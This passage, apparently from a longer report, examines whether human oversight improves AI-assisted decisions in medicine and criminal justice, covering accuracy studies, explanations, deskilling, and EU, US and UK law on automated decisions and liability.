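In one research project, people classifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. To raise the AI's accuracy from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. In the same project, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, so people changed the AI's right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

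A human check is least likely to improve accuracy on tasks where machines match or beat professionals, and the pressure to automate comes from those tasks. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, ethical and legal considerations aside, a person should be involved if they would do better by always following the AI. There are ethical reasons to want an accountable decision-maker, but that person won't necessarily make the decisions more accurate.

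Most of the AI in these experiments was older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the analysis probably contains some mistakes. The 0.35 figure also comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The agreement between the two analyses is still fairly convincing, because they share almost no studies. In medicine, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also found that clinicians using a language model did not always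 outperform the model alone.

If a person has to decide anyway, the relevant comparison is between people with the machine's advice and people without it, and on average people decide better with it.

### When explanations help

In the 2024 analysis, explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a user study in which explanations did not significantly improve performance compared with simply showing the AI's confidence in its answer.

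The 2026 analysis is more favourable to explanations. It found that working with an AI improved people's performance more when the AI gave explanations. It doesn't report a similar link between explanations and whether the person and the AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone. The systems that gave explanations may also have differed in other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the larger improvement.

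Feedback may account for some of the disagreement. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 2024 analysis's studies had learned the right answer after each case. When participants got explanations but no feedback, the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When they got both, the pair did better by 0.3. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

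It makes sense that feedback would help, because a doctor who learns the true diagnosis each time can discover that a heat map centred on the ribs usually goes with a wrong answer. Without feedback, she can only guess what the map means. But the evidence is thin, since participants received feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers, and none of them randomly assigned it. The favourable figure comes from 24 results, and its interval includes zero.

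An explanation also has to contain something the user doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-examined two experiments from this point of view. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text, where readers often miss the clues. They did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added hardly anything to what people could see for themselves.

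Even new information is useful only if it leads the user to do something. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked nine doctors how they would use a system that recommends drug doses. The doctors described checking the patient's record, messaging colleagues or phoning a pharmacist, any of which could reveal a wrong dose. But when one doctor was asked what they would do after seeing which variables the model had used, they could think only of trusting the application more, which would be harmful if the recommended dose were wrong.

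### Judges who override a risk score

A bail judge who overrides a risk score gets feedback on only some of her decisions. Suppose she thinks the tool has underestimated the risk posed by 20 defendants and jails them, although it recommended release. She never learns whether they would have committed crimes if released. If she instead releases 20 people whom the tool would have jailed and three of them commit crimes, she may well hear about those three. She can learn from this feedback to be more cautious, but she can't tell from it whether she is already too cautious.

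Researchers face the same missing outcomes. They can partly get around this, as the New York bail study did, by using the almost random assignment of cases to judges. If judges who often override the tool jail as many people as judges who seldom do, but more of the people they release commit crimes, their overrides are probably making predictions worse. The comparison is less clear if the judges who override often are also stricter or more lenient overall.

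By one estimate, at least a fifth of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, which is a reason to doubt that overrides generally help. But the estimate covers all their decisions, not just those in which they overrode a tool's advice, so it doesn't test this directly. A judge may also override a score for reasons other than prediction. For example, she may release a man because he is the only carer for a small child, and a slightly higher risk that he will miss a court date doesn't make that decision a mistake.

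The medical experiments suggest that explanations help when they give the overseer new information and when she gets feedback on her decisions. Both conditions may be missing in court. An explanation such as "three prior arrests" adds little to what a judge has already read in the file, and she may get no feedback on the people she jails.

### Loss of skill

Overseers may also get worse at the task because they use the machine. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

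If the doctors had become less vigilant, they would also be less likely to notice growths that the software missed. But this was not a randomised trial, so the patients who had colonoscopies without the software may have been different after its introduction, or something else may have changed between the two periods. The study also can't show whether a loss of skill would last, and Sánchez found no other direct evidence of one. The result is still a good reason to keep measuring how well doctors do without the software, which requires them to sometimes work without it.

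### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person nearest an automated system a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for its failure, although they had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the passengers, and a moral crumple zone protects the people who built the system or chose to use it.

If a doctor has sixty draft refusals to sign before the end of her shift and one of them leads to a death, the inquiry will find her signature on it. But the hospital decided how many drafts she would get, and the developer decided what she would see on the screen. She may therefore be the wrong person to blame, which is a different problem from the one Matthias worried about, where there is nobody to blame for a harm.

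Some failures are invisible to anyone who sees one patient at a time. Sánchez reports that in independent testing, the sepsis model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor might notice the false alarms, but a missed case produces no alert to question. Only someone with figures for the whole hospital could have discovered how bad the model was.

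Ben Green makes a related criticism of rules that require a person to oversee government algorithms. These rules depend on people being able to detect an algorithm's mistakes. If they can't, the requirement gives false reassurance and may help an agency adopt a system it could not otherwise justify. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

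This objection is strong when oversight is only nominal, but weaker when the overseer has enough time, independent information and real authority to disagree. There is little evidence about how accountability works in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that they often discussed accountability but rarely tested it.

One modest protection is to have doctors record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, without citing the recommendation itself as the reason. Sánchez supports this because it would make disagreements between doctors and systems visible. It would also take time, so a hospital that added this step without reducing the number of drafts could make the problem worse.

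### Dividing the work

Oversight seems to work better when checking the machine is much easier than doing its job. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can examine that spot in seconds. To check a diagnosis from a language model, she may have to do nearly all the reasoning herself. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why AI has helped doctors in screening but not in open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea.

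The order of work may matter too. According to Conti and colleagues, radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial first read each mammogram without the software's marks, so they had formed a view of the image before seeing any areas marked as suspicious. Because the trial didn't compare this with showing the marks immediately, it is unclear how much the order contributed to the good results.

Another option is to combine separate human and machine judgements instead of asking one person to correct the machine. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several people and several AI systems diagnosed written cases most accurately, because people and AI made different errors. Even a person who is less accurate than the machine can contribute, but *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*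 explains that this requires both to be well calibrated, meaning surer when they are more likely to be right. The team can then follow the doctor when she is sure and the machine is not.

Rajpurkar proposes going further by letting AI read the cases it is confident about. Doctors would read the rest and see the AI's advice only when they are unsure. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results than people alone achieved, and better results than whichever of the two did better alone. But under Rajpurkar's proposal, the AI would decide the cases it is confident about without review, so no doctor would see its mistakes in them.

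When a doctor reviews every case, the hospital can measure whether her review helps. It could mix cases with known answers into her queue, some with correct recommendations and some with planted mistakes, and keep her decisions on them from reaching patients. Counting how many of each she reverses gives $c$ and $w$. The hospital could then try giving her fewer cases or a different explanation, and count again.

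## What the law requires and who is liable

A hospital might break the law by letting a deep network refuse intensive-care beds, even if the network had passed every test. It might also owe damages to the family of the woman with pneumonia, or owe her an explanation, which the law defines more precisely than philosophers do. The rules differ greatly between Europe and the United States, and legislators wrote many of them before deep networks were common in hospitals or courts.

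### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court treats this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

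Health data need a further justification, either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent would be a poor basis for the bed network because some emergency patients are unconscious, and a woman who thinks she will lose her chance of a bed if she refuses is not choosing freely. The hospital would probably need a statute that allows it to allocate beds automatically.

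A separate directive covers personal data in criminal cases. It also prohibits solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them and guarantees human intervention. But its right of access, unlike the GDPR's, doesn't extend to the logic behind a decision.

### When a score counts as a decision

An organisation could easily avoid Article 22 if it only needed a person to sign each decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) blocked one way of doing this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that somebody would repay a loan and sent it to banks, which formally made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

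The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency would have no duty to explain the score and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated it.

Suppose a company runs the bed network on its own servers and sends the scores to a hospital, where doctors refuse a bed to nearly everyone who scores below 0.5. By the same reasoning, the company makes an automated decision each time it calculates a score. The answer is less clear if the hospital runs the network itself, since the same organisation would then hold the information and make the decision. But a doctor who signs sixty draft refusals and rejects none seems to add no more protection than the bank did.

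The hospital could defend itself with records showing that its doctors often depart from the score for reasons of their own. But if the network is excellent, careful doctors will agree with it nearly every time, and the hospital's statistics won't distinguish them from doctors who aren't checking. The hospital therefore has an incentive to encourage disagreement even when the score is right.

### What a meaningful explanation contains

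Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) clarifies much of what this means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her a bad credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

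An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the explanation against them.

The CJEU held that CK has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The company can't refuse on the grounds that its calculation is too complex to explain.

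This last kind of information is a counterfactual explanation. For example, the hospital could tell the woman with pneumonia that she would have got a bed if her lactate had been slightly lower. That would help her contest the refusal if the laboratory had mixed up her blood sample, and the court considers contesting a decision to be the main purpose of the right. But the court didn't decide whether the hospital could give only this explanation and leave out her age.

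The words "actually applied" suggest that an explanation has to be faithful. A heat map that looks the same after researchers randomise the network's weights should therefore fail. The judgment is less clear about which explanation would be enough for a decision based on a scan, because CK's data were facts such as her age and address, whereas a scan consists of pixels. The judgment also requires an explanation but not a justification, so the hospital could comply by admitting to a bad reason, though other laws might then make the refusal unlawful.

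Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. An Austrian statute generally allowed companies to refuse access requests on that ground, but the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that wants to keep information secret has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A judge can therefore check an explanation against a formula that the customer never sees. This procedure deals well with secrecy, but it does not make a complex model easier to understand.

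### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems even if they only advise. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A hospital could therefore give its doctors explanations and an override button without knowing whether the doctors' review makes decisions better or worse.

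Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people the right to have the organisation that used an AI system explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's right, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover decisions by a doctor or judge who followed a system's advice. The required explanation is closer to a justification of the decision than to an account of what happened inside the network.

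But Article 86 covers only systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The list includes triage of emergency patients, which probably covers the bed network, and help for judges in interpreting facts and law. Software that reads mammograms is usually high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, not because it is in Annex III. A woman whose cancer it missed would therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

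These rules were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for systems in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety laws. Machinery has moved to a separate regime, but medical devices must still meet the 2028 deadline, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

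The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026, but the article may be of little use for now. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a hospital could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply.

Systems already on the market by the new deadlines will be exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private hospital could keep using an old network indefinitely. If regulators decide that retraining counts as a significant change, the network's maker would also have a reason not to improve it.

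### A secret score at sentencing

American defendants have no general equivalent of the GDPR's right to an explanation, so Eric Loomis had to rely on the constitutional right to due process. Wisconsin prosecutors had charged him over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the secret risk score, rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison.

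In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of his COMPAS score because the company kept the formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence, reasoning that he could check the facts that went into the score, many of which came from public records or his own answers. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

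The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give other reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn judges that the formula is secret, that the score is based on data about groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about how it treats minorities.

Nobody in the case could find out how much each arrest counted toward Loomis's COMPAS score, although Loomis could check whether the number of arrests was right. The warnings don't solve this problem, because a judge who knows that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know how far to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in deciding the case. Under the European approach to trade secrets, the company would at least have had to show the formula to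 a court.

The rule that judges must give reasons other than the score is also hard to enforce. A judge who has seen a high score can sincerely cite the seriousness of the offence, and no appeal court can tell whether the sentence would have been shorter without the score. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal.

### Software that a doctor can check

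For medical software, American law treats explanation as a way to avoid regulation. Since 2016, a statute has exempted software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a mammogram or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
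- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

A network that reads scans fails the first condition, however good its explanations are. The bed network might meet that condition because it uses a patient's record, but it would have trouble meeting the last. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the test in January 2026. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the software's inputs, its logic or methods, the data they used to develop it and how they validated it. The agency also considers whether a decision is so urgent that a doctor would have no time to review the software's reasoning, as is often the case in an emergency department.

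An opaque network that fails the test can still be legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device. Unless the device is low-risk, the maker generally has to satisfy the agency that it is safe and effective before selling it. In many cases the maker can do so by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, without running a new trial of patient outcomes.

The law relies on doctors to check software they can understand and on the FDA to check software they can't. This makes sense if doctors can use an explanation to catch mistakes, but the experiment with biased advice and heat maps found little sign that they do. A simple points score that rated asthma patients as low-risk could escape the FDA's review because its rules are visible, and a busy doctor would then have to notice the error.

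### Courts' rules for their own judges

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary in England and Wales has set its own limits on judges' use of AI. Its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026, allows AI to support judges' decisions but not replace them. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case, assess evidence in a judge's place, or exercise a judge's discretion.

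*Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that a judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and remains "fully accountable" for it. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access. The courts have piloted AI to summarise documents, transcribe hearings and build chronologies.

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, wrote the statement. He was about to become Master of the Rolls, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. In 2023 he became the first British judge known to have used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes him as saying that he already knew the answer and could recognise whether the output was acceptable.

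That is an easy case for human review. A judge can't verify a summary of 5,000 pages of evidence that way without reading the pages. The rule that she stays accountable gives her a reason to be careful, but someone still has to decide how much checking each kind of task needs.

An official review of the criminal courts took a similar position in February 2026. The retired judge Sir Brian Leveson, who wrote it, wants AI to help clear the backlog by drafting documents, summarising case files and translating. According to Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* (2026), he warned against tools that forecast outcomes because they carry too much risk of bias. Yet bail prediction, which is a forecast of this kind, is the judicial task on which researchers have the best evidence that a machine could outperform judges.

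UNESCO's guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, also call for human oversight, but they do not bind states. Some courts have imposed stricter rules on their own judges. In July 2025, the High Court in the Indian state of Kerala prohibited district judges from using AI to reach findings or decide what order or judgment to make, and warned that those who did could face disciplinary action.

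These rules may not be permanent. Geoffrey Vos, Birss's predecessor as Master of the Rolls, thinks the public will probably come to accept decisions made by AI, according to Legal Cheek. That change would give courts less reason to leave decisions to judges if they do so only because the public currently expects it, but not if defendants are entitled to a human judge regardless of public opinion.

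### Who pays for a missed cancer

Suppose a hospital's software marks a mammogram as normal and a radiologist agrees, although a tumour is visible on the scan. Eighteen months later the patient learns she has advanced breast cancer, and she dies of it. Under the legal framework described in KG Legal's *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare* (2026), it is still hard to determine who is responsible when medical AI fails. Her family could sue the radiologist, the hospital or the software's maker, but they would have to prove something different against each.

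Anyone suing the radiologist would have to prove that she fell below the standard of a competent professional. Other radiologists can judge this by looking at the scan, without knowing how the software works. The software's "normal" tag is unlikely to excuse her if every competent radiologist would have seen the tumour. If many would have missed it, she probably wasn't negligent.

The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself, for example by buying the software without testing it on local patients, ignoring reports of missed cancers, or giving radiologists too little time for each scan. The family could prove this from purchasing records, audits and staff rotas. Like the claim against the radiologist, this one can succeed even if nobody explains why the software missed the tumour.

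The family also have to prove that the delay caused her death. Let $p$ be the chance of survival with prompt treatment and $q$ the chance after the delay. If nobody benefits from the delay, the probability that it caused a particular death is

$$\frac{p-q}{1-q}.$$

With $p = 85\%$ and $q = 75\%$, 25 of every 100 patients treated late die, and 15 of them would have died anyway. The probability that the delay caused this woman's death is therefore 10 in 25, or 40%, and even a perfect explanation of the network would not change that figure. A court that requires more than 50% would reject the claim, although some legal systems compensate families for a lost chance of survival.

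### Presuming a defect

In the past, a black box protected the defendant most when the claim was against the maker. Under product liability law, a maker has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the maker was not careless, but the injured person has to prove the defect. The EU's 1985 product liability directive also left it unclear whether software was a product.

The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so many systems now in hospitals still fall under the old rules. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A single missed cancer doesn't prove a defect, because software accurately advertised as catching 80% of cancers will miss 20 in every 100 even when it works as promised.

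The family's claim could proceed like this:

1. They present enough facts to make their claim plausible, and the court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the maker doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the software was defective.
3. If the maker does disclose it, technical or scientific complexity may still make the defect or its link to the death excessively difficult to prove. The family then only have to show that what they can't prove is likely.
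4. The court presumes the rest, and the maker has a chance to rebut the presumption.

Suppose the disclosed records show that the software misses 20% of cancers overall but 45% in women with dense breasts, like the patient, and that the maker never warned hospitals about this. The family could argue that a defect is likely without knowing which weights caused it. The network's opacity then puts the maker at a disadvantage, because the maker has to persuade the court that the software was safe. This gives it a good reason to find out how the network works.

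The presumption means the family can be compensated without an explanation of why the software missed the tumour. But the maker might then pay without anyone finding out the reason, and other hospitals might go on using the software.

The presumption also doesn't apply to claims that the radiologist or the hospital was negligent, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

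The new directive offers even less to someone jailed because of a defective risk score, since it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not the loss of liberty itself. The European Convention on Human Rights gives a right to compensation for unlawful detention, but a detention can be lawful even if the prediction behind it was wrong.
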